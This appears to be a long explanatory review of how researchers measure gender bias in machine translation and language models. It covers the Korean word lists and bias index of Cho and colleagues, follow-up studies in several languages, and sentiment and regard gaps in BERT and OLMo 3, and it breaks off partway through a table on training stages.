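If a translator associates money with men, "rich" would lower the share of "she" on the positive list and "poor" would raise it on the negative one. A researcher could then conclude that the translator links women with unpleasant qualities, when it links them only with having less money.

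**Sexual orientation.** The Korean word for a homosexual person applies to women and men, but English has the word "lesbian" for women. A translation system that outputs "gay" may use "he" to match. The pronoun would partly reflect English vocabulary and partly reflect descriptions of gay people in the training text, which may be hostile whatever the person's gender.

**Disability.** Doctors diagnose some conditions, such as autism, more often in men and others more often in women, so the pronoun could depend on which conditions a researcher included. Text about disability also ranges from medical notes to insults, so a single negative label would combine different uses.

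**Academic background.** In many countries, families long gave sons more schooling than daughters. "She is uneducated" might reflect that history or a low opinion of women's intelligence, and the pronoun alone doesn't show which. The word also suggests low income, so it has the same problem as "poor".

A few job titles such as "doctor" could pull the positive list towards men. They would also appear in the separate job list, so the two lists would no longer measure different things. A translator may also connect the status word "unemployed" with men if its training text presents earning a living as a man's duty.

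Cho and colleagues end their list of categories with "etc.", so they may have removed other kinds of words too. These could include words about age, religion, nationality or marital status. "Unmarried", for example, was among the negative adjectives most associated with women in the digitised books, and calling it negative expresses a prejudice. Another team following the published categories would have to decide for itself whether to remove such words.

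### Eight words through the two questions

The table shows the results of both questions for eight candidates. Cho and colleagues say they kept "kind" and the phrase for good manners, and removed "poor". The other results are what their questions seem to imply.

| Candidate | Clear polarity? | Prejudice in the label? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind | yes, positive | no | keep |
| poor | yes, negative | yes, about wealth | remove |
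| cute | yes, positive | yes, about appearance | remove |
| unfaithful | yes, negative | probably not, since it judges conduct | keep |
| diligent | yes, positive | not obviously | keep |
| strong | usually positive | depends on the meaning | uncertain |
| well-mannered | yes, positive | perhaps slightly, about class | keep |
| knowledgeable | yes, positive | perhaps, about education | uncertain |

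"Diligent" passes because it praises effort, which people of any rank can make. Calling diligence good doesn't depend on the prejudice, which some people hold, that the rich are diligent and the poor are lazy. Cho and colleagues cite a news article about Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". Such a pairing is evidence of the bias the researchers are looking for, so the word is useful in the test and shouldn't be removed merely because it attracts a stereotype.

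"Strong" is harder to classify because it can describe a body or a character. When it praises a body, it is close to the excluded word "tall" and implies that a weak or disabled body is worse. When it praises character, it is more like "brave". The source dictionary gives a score of +2 to a phrase meaning "vigorous and strong", but the phrase doesn't make clear which sense is meant. A list builder could avoid the ambiguity with an expression that refers only to character, such as "strong-willed".

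The difficulty with "well-mannered" comes partly from the English word, which suggests etiquette and upbringing, qualities people often connect with class. The Korean phrase, *toymtoymika ttwienan*, praises a person's character in general. Researchers therefore need to screen words in the source language, since those are the words being translated.

Three speakers could easily disagree about whether "knowledgeable" belongs with "uneducated", a word Cho and colleagues removed, because a person can learn a lot without much schooling. Cho and colleagues required unanimity on the first question, but for the second they say only that they checked the words thoroughly, so it is unclear how they resolved a case like this.

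The earlier test by Prates and colleagues had no such screen. They selected their 21 adjectives by hand from the thousand most frequent in a corpus of American English, partly because many frequent adjectives can't describe people. The selection includes "desirable" and "successful", which would probably fail the second question because "desirable" often refers to looks and "successful" to status. Each of the 21 words accounts for almost 5% of the total.

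### The separate list of job titles

Cho and colleagues still wanted to test occupations, because people most expect gender bias in translation to involve jobs. They collected official titles from a South Korean government employment website and removed duplicates. They then dropped titles that specify gender, such as the words for male ballet dancers and for women who dive for seafood (*haynye*). They also dropped words that express hatred of a group, which left 735 titles.

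A gender-open test must exclude gendered titles, because if the source sentence calls someone a woman diver, "she" is the correct translation. Prates and colleagues removed English titles such as "waiter/waitress" for the same reason. This filter applies only to the wording of a title, so a gender-neutral word for "nurse" passes even though most nurses are women.

According to Cho and colleagues, these steps made the job titles "free from sentiment polarity", even if some of them appear in the sentiment dictionary. This claim is too strong, because removing hateful words excludes one kind of extremely negative title but doesn't show that people feel neutral about the rest. Cho and colleagues also excluded "doctor" from the sentiment lists to avoid endorsing a judgment that people commonly make, which suggests that people don't feel neutral about every job title.

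The claim holds in a narrower sense, because the researchers don't label any job as good or bad and so their test doesn't endorse a ranking of occupations. But a translation system may have learned such a ranking, which could still affect the pronoun it chooses. The job list is therefore unlabelled for polarity but not necessarily neutral. Looking up all 735 titles in the sentiment dictionary and asking Korean speakers to rate them for pleasantness and prestige would test this directly.

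### From 1,059 items to 4,236 sentences

Together the three lists contain 124 + 200 + 735 = 1,059 items. Cho and colleagues put each item into four sentences, using either the informal pronoun *kyay* or the formal *ku salam*, with or without the polite ending *-yo*. This gives 1,059 × 2 × 2 = 4,236 sentences.

Every item appears in all four versions, so the effect of formality can't be confused with the effect of vocabulary. If researchers had paired *ku salam* mostly with job titles and *kyay* mostly with personality traits, a lean towards "he" in formal sentences might have come from the jobs. The 4,236 sentences aren't independent pieces of evidence, though, since four sentences about the same engineer are likely to give related results.

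The researchers then divided the sentences into seven overlapping sets:

| Set | Sentences | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| positive | 496 | 124 items × 4 |
| negative | 800 | 200 items × 4 |
| occupation | 2,940 | 735 items × 4 |
| informal, formal | 2,118 each | all items × 2 politeness levels |
| impolite, polite | 2,118 each | all items × 2 pronouns |

Only the first three sets separate sentiment from occupation. In each of the other four, 69% of the sentences contain job titles, 19% negative items and 12% positive items. The formal and informal sets can be compared fairly because both have the same mix, but the result for either set on its own mostly reflects the sentences with job titles.

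The lists also differ slightly in grammar. The template changes when the inserted item is a noun phrase, so job titles take a different sentence ending from adjectives. This could in principle affect the translation, although there is no particular reason to expect it to favour one gender.

### Missing information and possible improvements

Cho and colleagues made their sentences and code public, so other researchers can inspect the words that remained. They don't report how often the three speakers agreed, how many words each question removed, or how strongly Korean speakers associate the remaining words with women or men.

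Agreement figures would be easy to add. Since most entries in the dictionary are negative, speakers would agree fairly often by chance, and a standard correction takes this into account:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About two thirds of the positive and negative entries are negative. Two speakers who guessed in those proportions would agree about 56% of the time. If speakers agreed on 90% of the words, their agreement corrected for chance would be (0.90 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.77. Reporting this separately for the two questions would be useful, because people probably agree more readily that "poor" is unpleasant than that labelling it negative is prejudiced.

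Gender association needs its own ratings, and *Development of Korean Gender Role Identity Inventory* (2002) offers a partial model. The study had 18 experts screen an initial list of 78 personality traits and collected answers from 1,127 people. It then used factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, to arrive at 15 masculine traits, 15 feminine traits and 15 that are socially desirable without belonging to either gender. The traits in the last group resemble those needed for a list of positive words. However, the inventory is more than two decades old and was designed to measure people's gender identity. For a new word list, it would be more direct to ask current speakers which gender they associate with each word, as the Glasgow Norms did for English, and how desirable the quality is in a woman and in a man.

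To check job titles, a list builder could use a survey of how people perceive jobs, like the one Farkas and Németh compared with their Hungarian translations. They found that the translations were closer to these perceptions than to employment statistics, which suggests that checking against statistics alone is not enough.

Later adaptations of the Korean test did not always include its full word screening. Gupta, Ramesh and Singh (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation*, translated the Korean job list but took their 820 positive and 738 negative words from English sentiment lists. They generally followed the Korean guidelines and had native speakers check the job titles for gender associations. But the only check they describe for the sentiment words is for errors, which would not remove a correctly translated word for "rich" or "ugly".

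For *Gender Bias in Nepali-English Machine Translation*, Khadka and Bhattarai (2025) then translated 533 positive and 600 negative words from the Hindi lists, again checking for errors. They found the Korean jobs only partly relevant to Nepal, so they added 321 official titles and 314 traditional ones. Some traditional titles, such as those for coppersmiths and goldsmiths, became family names, and one refers to the priests of a particular caste. Titles like these may bring a person's caste or family background into the test along with the job.

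They also checked whether the translation systems recognised the words, which Cho and colleagues don't report doing. Google Translate mistranslated about 15% of the official titles and 23% of the traditional ones. When a system mistranslates a title, the pronoun it chooses is weak evidence of how it treats people in that job. Khadka and Bhattarai therefore kept only titles that all three systems recognised, which left 81% of the official titles and 70% of the traditional ones. This improved the individual sentences but shifted the list towards official titles. Anyone who adds such a filter should publish each rejected word and the reason for rejecting it, so that others can restore the words and see whether the result changes.

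## What did separate lists reveal about translation systems?

In 2019, Cho and colleagues translated their 4,236 Korean sentences into English with the public services Google Translate, Naver's Papago and Kakao's translator. They recorded whether each translation described the person as a woman, a man or neither, and combined the results into a score called the translation gender bias index.

### How the index works

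For any one set of sentences, the score is

P = √(p_w × p_m + p_n)

Here p_w is the share of translations with a female word such as "she" or "girl", p_m is the share with a male word, and p_n is the share with neither, as in "the person". The three shares sum to 1. A system's index is the unweighted average of P over all seven overlapping sets of sentences.

A high score is meant to be good. P is 1 if every translation is neutral and 0 if every translation has the same gender. For a given share of neutral translations, the product p_w × p_m is largest when "she" and "he" split the rest evenly, so that each has (1 − p_n)/2. The highest possible score is then

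√((1 − p_n)²/4 + p_n) = (1 + p_n)/2

A system that never translates neutrally therefore can't score above 0.5, even if it divides its pronouns perfectly. These examples show how the score behaves:

| "she" | "he" | neutral | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.30 |
| 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

A system that uses "she" in 10% of its translations and "he" in the rest gets the same score as one that does the reverse, so the score shows how strongly a system favors one gender but not which one. A system that never uses "she" can also score the same as one that splits its translations evenly between "she" and "he", if it translates a quarter of the sentences neutrally.

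Cho and colleagues took the square root to soften the penalty for gendered pronouns, which most systems used almost all the time. The square root also makes the score very sensitive to small changes in the share of "she" when that share is low. An increase from 0% to 1% raises P from 0 to 0.10, while an increase from 40% to 50% raises it only from 0.49 to 0.50. Stańczak considers the index suitable where the male default is the main risk, which fits this sensitivity.

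### What the three Korean systems did

The table shows the share of "she" for each list, with P in brackets. Neutral translations made up at most 0.4% of any list, so nearly all translations that weren't "she" were "he".

| List | Google | Papago | Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive words | 23.6% (0.43) | 7.9% (0.27) | 1.6% (0.13) |
| negative words | 13.6% (0.35) | 3.5% (0.19) | 1.8% (0.13) |
| job titles | 6.9% (0.25) | 5.0% (0.22) | 1.5% (0.12) |
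| index over all seven sets | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

All three systems mostly used "he" for every list. Google and Papago used "she" more often for positive words than for negative ones, the opposite of what Cho and colleagues had suspected. Kakao's shares for the three lists differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, which gives no sign that it treated the lists differently.

One sentence in the paper contradicts these figures by describing Google's and Papago's scores on positive words, and Kakao's score on negative words, as relatively low. In the table, each of these is the system's highest score among the three lists. The paper's next sentences agree with the table, so "low" is probably a mistake.

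The four sets for formality and politeness make up more than half of the index, and each consists mostly of job titles. Averaging P over only the three separate lists gives 0.34 for Google, 0.23 for Papago and 0.13 for Kakao. The order stays the same, but Google's lead over Papago grows from 0.05 to 0.12.

The way researchers divide the sentences also affects the score. Google's formal and informal sets average 0.23, while its polite and impolite sets average 0.30, although both pairs contain the same translations. A pair scores lower if one set contains nearly all the "she" translations and the other nearly none than if they are spread across both sets. Cho and colleagues discuss this in an appendix.

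### Three calculations from the published figures

Cho and colleagues' figures allow three further calculations that the paper doesn't make. The first is what a single mixed list would have shown. Weighting Google's three shares by the number of sentences gives

(496 × 0.236 + 800 × 0.136 + 2,940 × 0.069) / 4,236 = 0.101

A researcher with one list would have reported that Google uses "she" 10% of the time. This combined rate is less than half the rate for positive words and about one and a half times the rate for jobs. It does not match the rate for any of the three classes, and it is close to the rate for jobs only because 69% of the sentences contain job titles.

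The second calculation compares systems tested on different lists. Google wrote "she" more often than Papago on every list the two systems share. But if one team had tested Papago on the positive words and another had tested Google on the job titles, Papago would have scored 7.9% and Google 6.9%, so Papago would have looked slightly less skewed towards men.

The third separates Google's sentences by pronoun. Google never wrote "she" for the formal *ku salam* ("the person"), so all its "she" translations came from the half of the sentences with the informal *kyay*. Its rates for the informal half are therefore twice the published ones:

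| List | "she" with *kyay* | "she" with *ku salam* |
|---|---|---|
| positive words | 47% | 0% |
| negative words | 27% | 0% |
| job titles | 14% | 0% |

For positive words with *kyay*, P is √(0.47 × 0.53), or about 0.50, practically the highest score possible without neutral translations. But the index uses only the total for each pronoun, so Google would get 0.50 if it chose pronouns at random, and also if it wrote "she" for every word about warmth and "he" for every word about ability. A translator could therefore get a near-perfect score on this set while stereotyping every word in it.

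The 20-point gap between positive and negative words is too large to attribute to chance. Each word appears twice with *kyay*, once in a polite sentence and once in a plain one. Even if the two versions always got the same pronoun, leaving only 124 and 200 independent answers, the gap would be about 3.6 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. It is uncertain which property of the positive words produced the gap, because nobody rated the lists for gender association.

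Papago's figures are inconsistent. The seven sets group the same 4,236 sentences by list, by pronoun and by politeness, so each grouping should give the same total of "she" translations. The total is about 429 in every grouping for Google and about 67 for Kakao, but for Papago it is about 213 by list, 409 by pronoun and 490 by politeness. The service may have given different answers on different runs, or the table may contain an error. Either way, Papago's shares of 7.9%, 3.5% and 5.0% and its index are less reliable than those of the other systems.

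### Volume bias and social bias

Cho and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing volume bias, which favours "he" for every word, from social bias, which can favour either gender depending on the word. Because social bias towards "she" can offset volume bias, they warn that a higher share of "she" doesn't prove that a system is less biased.

To tell whether social bias or volume bias explained the results, the researchers looked at individual jobs. Google tended to translate engineers, technicians and professors as male, and fashion designers and hairdressers as female. The researchers interpreted this as social bias offsetting volume bias. Kakao used "he" for almost every job, with rare exceptions in design and nursing. They interpreted this as volume bias that nothing had offset. Google therefore scores twice as high as Kakao on job titles, largely because it follows stereotypes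 about hairdressers and designers.

Papago fitted neither pattern. It often made researchers and engineers female and people in cooking jobs male. Cho and colleagues guessed that Naver had adjusted the system to reduce gender bias in jobs, and they considered the effect an improvement. The female engineers are reasonable evidence of an adjustment, since a system that had only learned from ordinary text would be unlikely to produce them. The male cooks are weaker evidence, because many professional chefs are men. The paper cites no statement from Naver. If Papago's answers varied between runs, some of the surprising pronouns may have been unstable too.

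Their explanation of the results for the formal pronoun is also open to question. They suggest that formal text, such as news and technical reports, tends to describe men, so a system learns to connect formality with "he". But polite sentence endings made little difference to Google, which wrote "she" in 9.6% of polite sentences and 10.6% of impolite ones. *Ku salam* also differs from *kyay* in that it contains the word for "person" and its first word is spelled like *ku*, the Korean for "he". Either difference could lead a system to choose "he" regardless of formality.

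A study of Turkish offers some support for the idea that the word "person" matters. Ciora, Iren and Alikhani (2021), in *Examining Covert Gender Bias*, put 97 adjectives into two templates, "S/he is [word]" and "S/he is someone who is [word]". Of the sentences that got "she" in the shorter template, 74% changed to "he" in the longer one, while only 3% changed in the other direction. They had expected this because linguistic research had shown that Turkish speakers tend to imagine a man when they hear a neutral word such as *insan* ("human").

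### The earlier test in twelve languages

Prates and colleagues tested far more languages than the Korean test did, but only one system, Google Translate, in April 2018. For job titles, 58.9% of the translations had a male pronoun, 15.9% a neutral one and only 11.8% a female one, although women made up 35.9% of workers in the same jobs on average. They couldn't identify a pronoun in the remaining translations.

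The rate varied by field, from 4.2% "she" in science and engineering to 23.5% in education. It varied even more by source language:

| Source language | "she" | "he" | neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 34.4% | 56.6% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 34.3% | 58.3% | 0% |
| Turkish | 2.7% | 62.8% | 18.7% |
| Japanese | 0% | 66.9% | 24.4% |
| Basque | 0.4% | 5.5% | 58.6% |

The overall 11.8% therefore combines languages as well as jobs. The Basque row also shows how strongly neutral translations affect the Korean index. Without the sentences that have no identifiable pronoun, Basque gets a P of about 0.95, although "he" is 14 times as common as "she". Hungarian, where "he" is less than twice as common, gets about 0.48.

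Prates and colleagues included 21 adjectives as preliminary evidence that the bias extends beyond jobs. The published totals for these adjectives add up to more than 100%, so they can't be percentages of a single whole. Averaging the rows for the individual words gives 14.7% "she", 49.4% "he" and 19.5% neutral, fairly close to the result for jobs.

The adjectives weren't sorted by polarity, but the results for each word allow a rough attempt. Eleven fairly clearly positive words ("happy", "brave", "smart", "strong", "polite", "desirable", "loving", "sympathetic", "modest", "successful" and "mature") got "she" 18% of the time. Six fairly clearly negative ones ("sad", "wrong", "afraid", "dumb", "cruel" and "guilty") got it 9% of the time. The difference is in the same direction as Google's Korean result, but it is fragile. Every word's percentage is a multiple of one eleventh, so each seems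 to rest on only eleven translations. Adding just "shy" to the negative group raises that group's share from 9% to 13%.

The small numbers also make individual words hard to interpret. Prates and colleagues write that "desirable" leans towards women, but their table shows "she" in one of its eleven translations and "he" in four. "Guilty" is clearer, with eight male translations and no female ones.

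### The index in Hindi

Gupta and colleagues tested Google Translate and a smaller Hindi-English model, built with the OpenNMT software, with the index. They put each word on their three lists into sentences with three gender-neutral Hindi pronouns that differ in formality.

Their scores can't be compared directly with the Korean ones. They print the formula with a square root, but their numbers match it only without one. For Google on positive words, for instance, 0.159 × 0.308 + 0.533 = 0.582, which is the score they report. With the square root it would be 0.76. The table restores the root and adds the share of "she" among translations that have a gender:

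| List (Google) | "she" | "he" | neutral | P with the root | "she" among gendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive words | 15.9% | 30.8% | 53.3% | 0.76 | 34% |
| negative words | 15.8% | 36.0% | 48.1% | 0.73 | 31% |
| job titles | 16.1% | 57.1% | 26.8% | 0.60 | 22% |

The paper prints the score where the neutral share for negative words should be, apparently by mistake. The 48.1% used here is a reconstruction, the value that reproduces the score.

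Gupta and colleagues conclude that jobs show more bias than sentiment words, citing a low share of "she". But Google's share of "she" is almost identical for positive words, negative words and jobs. Jobs score worse because Google translated them neutrally about half as often as sentiment words, and mostly used "he" instead. Gendered translations alone support the conclusion better, because among them "she" is rarest for jobs. The smaller model has the same order, with about 24% for positive words, 19% for negative words and 9% for jobs.

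Neutral translations also determine which system scores higher overall. The smaller model averages 0.61 and Google 0.50, even though Google writes "she" about two to four times as often on each of the three lists. Some of this neutrality may be accidental. The polite pronoun *ve* usually refers to several people in modern Hindi, as Gupta and colleagues note, and both systems score far higher on polite sentences than on any other set. A system that translates *ve* as a plural "they" gets the same credit as one that uses "they" to avoid assigning a gender.

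Later work on Hindi criticized the index. *Don't Overlook the Grammatical Gender* (2023) found that it gave several systems almost the same score. Yet when the Hindi sentence's grammar revealed the person's gender, Google did better than the other systems, which did no better than random guessing. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) argues that an index based on neutral translations is often impractical, because a writer may have a gender in mind that the source language doesn't express, and showing both versions is then more useful. Both papers favor sentences with grammatical clues, which have a right answer. But such sentences measure accuracy and can't show what a system assumes when there are no clues.

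### Icelandic: personality and appearance point in opposite directions

In Google's Korean results, the female pronoun appeared more often with positive words than with negative ones. In *Mean Machine Translations*, Sólmundsdóttir, Guðmundsdóttir and colleagues (2022) found the reverse for words about personality. They translated English sentences such as "I am strong" into Icelandic, where the adjective must take a masculine or feminine form that shows the speaker's gender. Their list had 256 adjectives for personality and 65 for appearance, each labelled positive, negative or neutral.

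Google Translate was tested in March 2020, March 2021 and October 2021. In the first test, 60% of the personality words that came out masculine were positive, and 60% of those that came out feminine were negative. Appearance words showed the opposite pattern, with words like "pretty" and "gorgeous" more often feminine and words like "ugly" more often masculine. The appearance pattern almost disappeared in 2021 and then returned in a weaker form, though with only 65 words it could easily fluctuate. Vélþýðing.is, a translator developed in Iceland, did not show the personality pattern in October 2021.

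If the researchers had put all 321 words into one positive and one negative list, the two patterns would have partly cancelled each other out. This directly supports removing or separating words about appearance, which Cho and colleagues had done for ethical reasons.

The percentages don't show how large the effect is, because they describe the mix of words within each gender, not how often each kind of word was given each gender. Suppose 200 of the 256 personality words came out masculine and 56 feminine. Positive words would then have taken the feminine form at most 16% of the time. If the split was 128 to 128, they could have taken it as much as 40% of the time. Both cases are consistent with the published 60%.

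The personality list also includes words that don't describe personality, such as "rich", "poor", "educated", "famous", "gay" and "lesbian", most of which belong to categories that the Korean test excluded. "Lesbian" makes the feminine form correct rather than biased, and "feminine" and "masculine" on the appearance list often justify a gendered form too. These few words wouldn't produce the whole pattern, but testing the lists without them would show how much they contribute. The result could differ from the Korean one because of the words, the language, the first-person template or changes to Google's system between 2019 and 2020, and comparing the two studies can't separate these causes.

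### Turkish: changing polarity while keeping the job

In their Turkish study, Ciora and colleagues translated 1,617 job titles with four commercial systems in April 2021. The share of "she" was 1.1% for Google, 1.2% for Amazon, 3.8% for Microsoft and 5.1% for SYSTRAN, while women made up 32% of the Turkish workforce. On a separate list of adjectives, SYSTRAN's share rose to 24.5%, while the other three stayed at about 2% or 3%. A single mixed list would have hidden this difference in how SYSTRAN translated job titles and adjectives.

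They then added "very good", "good", "bad" or "very bad" to each job title. The job stays the same, so its gender association can't explain differences between the four versions. In one example, "She is an intensive care unit nurse" became "He is a very bad intensive care unit nurse".

The first two columns of figures below are from the study. The last is an estimate of how many "she" translations the systems gained or lost in total. It assumes that each percentage refers to the sentences that started with that pronoun, about 180 with "she" and 6,290 with "he".

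| Added words | "she" became "he" | "he" became "she" | Estimated change in "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 12.7% | 0.44% | +5 |
| good | 15.0% | 0.39% | −3 |
| bad | 33.5% | 0.05% | −58 |
| very bad | 38.2% | 0.10% | −63 |

Ciora and colleagues emphasise that adding any of these adjectives makes a "she" more likely to change than a "he". That is true, but about 35 times as many sentences had "he", so changing a tiny percentage of them to "she" can make up for every "she" lost. The total number of sentences with "she" hardly changes with "good" and "very good", but falls by about a third with "bad" and "very bad".

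Negative words made these systems more likely to choose "he" even when the job stayed the same, which agrees with Google's Korean result. But the evidence is limited to about 180 translations, nearly half of them from SYSTRAN, and covers only the few jobs that the systems connected with women in the first place. "Bad" before a job title criticises someone's competence, so the result may not extend to words for unkindness or dishonesty.

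### How language models translate neutral pronouns

General-purpose language models now do much of the work of dedicated translation systems, and researchers have tested how several of them translate neutral pronouns. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) collected 3,950 sentences and translated them from six languages without grammatical gender, including Persian, Finnish and Turkish. Each sentence mentions a woman and a man and then uses a pronoun that could refer to either. In one Turkish example, Sally and Adam are rivals, and the pronoun refers to the one who runs faster.

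On sentences where a stereotype might influence the choice, a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote "he" 60% of the time and "she" 22%. Google Translate wrote "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%. GPT-4 used fewer male pronouns mainly because it wrote "they" or "one" 15% of the time, compared with 1% for Google Translate.

Zahraei and Emami also report how many times more often each system chose "he" than "she" for different topics:

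| Topic of the sentence | Google Translate | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| leadership | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| traditionally masculine traits | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| professional success | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| physical ability | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| feminine traits | 2.8 | 1.5 |

Both systems preferred "he" even for feminine traits, so a male default and stereotypes seem to operate together. The topics don't separate polarity from status, though, because leadership and professional success are both favourable and high-status, and no matching sentences describe failure or low status.

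They also retrained a small open translation model, mBART-50, on part of their collection. The retrained model used a neutral pronoun in 93% of the stereotype sentences in the test set, up from under 1%, but translated ordinary text slightly worse. It learned to write "one", as in "One runs faster", which leaves the gender unspecified but sounds unnatural.

The Korean informal pronoun has had a more recent test too. Yim, in *Preserving Ambiguity*, used three OpenAI models in July 2025 to translate 183 sentences from Kim Hye-jin's novel *Concerning My Daughter*. In these sentences a mother refers to her daughter's partner as *geu ae*, the full form of *kyay*. With a simple request to translate, the models mostly avoided gender:

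| Translation | Female words | Male words | Ungendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79 | 15 | 155 |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 32 | 165 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 10 | 185 |
| human translator | 122 | 1 | 123 |

Most of the models' ungendered words were nouns such as "child" and "kid". When the models used a gendered word, it was usually female, whereas Google usually used male words for template sentences in 2019. This doesn't show that the male default has gone. The character is a woman, and although the models translated each sentence separately, a sentence from a novel can contain clues to gender that a template such as "S/he is kind" doesn't.

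The instructions had a large effect on how many gendered words GPT-4o used. When Yim told it that the character was a woman named Lane, the count rose from 69 to 215. When the prompt also asked it to preserve ambiguity where appropriate, the count fell to 158. A language model's bias score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. These counts come from a single run at a setting that allows random variation, so small differences mean little.

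The novel also shows a limit of the Korean index. Its formula gives GPT-4o's plain translation about 0.86 and the human translation about 0.71. The human translation scored lower because the translator knew who the character was and could use "she" correctly, not because it was more biased.

Newer models still strongly default to masculine job titles. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) translated 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish and French with systems including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, and found that every system favoured masculine job titles. Women are 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, but on average the systems used the masculine form about 24 times as often as men's share of the job would predict. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently made feminine.

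Murillo and colleagues also measured how closely each system followed the actual mix of women and men across jobs. For Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. This helps to separate the two biases that Cho and colleagues described, because a male default alone would give a correlation near zero, and also learning which jobs women do would raise it. GPT-5 appears to have both biases. Masculine forms in Spanish and French can also refer to people in general, so they are weaker evidence of a male assumption than "he" is in English.

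Zahraei and Emami sort sentences by topic, Yim follows one character, and Murillo and colleagues use only job titles, so none of these three studies of language models compares positive words, negative words and jobs. *Beyond Binary Gender* (2024) presents a translation test for language models that uses ambiguous attitude words instead of jobs. Separate lists are still used mainly in adaptations of the Korean test, such as Khadka and Bhattarai's Nepali study.

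## Does gender still matter when the job is held fixed?

Language systems still treat a woman and a man differently when a text gives them the same job, though this difference is usually much smaller than the difference between jobs. The size and direction of the gender difference depend on the system, its training and what researchers measure.

### Plain sentences about twenty jobs

In *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019) ran an early test of this kind. They combined 20 pairs of nouns, such as "this boy" and "this girl", with 20 professions to make 800 sentences like "This girl is a pilot". The sentences state facts and aren't meant to sound positive or negative. Three sentiment classifiers, all trained on film reviews, then estimated the probability that each sentence was positive.

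| Classifier | Average for women minus average for men |
|---|---|
| logistic regression on word counts | +0.035 |
| BiLSTM, a neural network that takes word order into account | +0.077 |
| BERT, a larger network trained on general text before the reviews | −0.040 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The first two are in the same direction as in the film reviews, where 60% of sentences with a female noun were positive, compared with 54% of those with a male noun. BERT was trained on the same reviews, but its difference is in the opposite direction. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suggest that BERT's earlier training on general text may be the reason.

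The differences between jobs were far larger than those between genders. BERT gave sentences about scientists an average of 0.99 and sentences about truck drivers 0.34, a gap 16 times as large as its gender gap. Sentences about truck drivers scored lowest with all three classifiers, and BERT's scores tended to rise with a job's typical earnings. Other job scores came from coincidences in the training text. "Secretary" ranked near the top for the two simpler classifiers because the reviews included praise for a 2002 film called *Secretary*.

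BERT's gap between women and men also varies from job to job, which the average doesn't show. When the researchers replaced the profession with "person", the sentences about women scored 0.039 higher than those about men. They scored 0.132 lower with "flight attendant", 0.126 lower with "bartender" and 0.116 lower with "clerk". Sentences about women had their largest advantage with "pilot". Most flight attendants are women and most pilots are men, so the results for these two jobs are the reverse of the penalty that Valentino described for people who do work associated with the other gender.

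The pair "spinster" and "bachelor" accounts for about half of BERT's overall gender gap. Sentences with "spinster" scored 0.404 lower than those with "bachelor", which contributes −0.020 to the 20-pair average of −0.040. The other 19 pairs average −0.021. "Spinster" also implies an age and has long been used as an insult, so the words that researchers use for women and men can be confounded, just as adjectives and job titles can.

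### Stories about workers in fifteen jobs

Gadhia and colleagues compared the effects of gender, job and education in longer texts. They used OLMo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote stories of up to 300 words about workers in 15 jobs, from carpenter to professor.

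In the half of the study that stated a gender, the researchers crossed the 15 jobs with two genders and two levels of education to make 60 profiles. They gave each profile to four versions of the model at four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the wording is, and collected ten stories for each combination, or 9,600 in total. The half without a stated gender had 30 profiles and 20 stories for each combination, which made another 9,600.

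One classifier scored every sentence for sentiment, with no neutral option, and another scored it for regard. After averaging the sentences in each story and the ten stories in each set, the researchers fitted a regression of this form:

score = a + b × woman + stage + (extra effect of the stage for women) + c × university + job + temperature

Here b is the gender gap in the base model, which has learned only to continue text. Gadhia and colleagues report all effects in standard deviations of the score. Each data point is an average of ten stories, so these units are smaller than the typical difference between single stories, and an effect of 0.5 would look smaller to someone comparing just two stories.

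In the base model, stories about women had higher regard by 0.20 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.33. The gap in sentiment was 0.04, which isn't significant. A university education raised regard by 0.54 and sentiment by 0.48. These are some of the effects of the job on regard, compared with stories about artists:

| Job | Effect on regard |
|---|---|
| teacher | +1.20 |
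| professor | +0.98 |
| nurse | +0.86 |
| doctor | +0.76 |
| engineer | +0.29 |
| secretary | +0.13 |
| carpenter | −0.09 |
| mechanic | −0.95 |

The job accounts for about 28% of the total variation in regard, much more than education (7%) or gender (3%). These shares follow from the published coefficients because every combination of factors appears equally often. The distance from teacher to mechanic is 2.15, more than ten times the gender gap, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets the two most extreme of 15 jobs against the averages of two genders.

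Women and men have identical jobs in these stories, so b would be the same without the job terms. Those terms mainly show how large the job effects are. The balance also produces some unlikely people, such as doctors who never attended university, and the model may write about them differently from the doctors it would invent itself.

The regression has no term for combinations of gender and job, so the gap of 0.20 is an average over the 15 jobs. It could combine a large advantage for female teachers with a disadvantage for female mechanics. BERT's results for pilots and flight attendants show that such differences can occur.

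### How further training changed the gender gaps

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it. OLMo 3 went through three more stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses.
- Direct preference optimization uses pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a program can check.

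The next table shows the base gap plus the extra effect of each stage for women. A positive number means a higher score for stories about women. "Variety" is how much the ten stories in a set differ in content, measured by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.

| Version of the model | Regard | Sentiment | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | +0.20 | +0.04 | +0.23 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | +0.25 | +0.51 | −0.50 |
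| after preference optimization | +0.49 | +0.40 | −0.44 |
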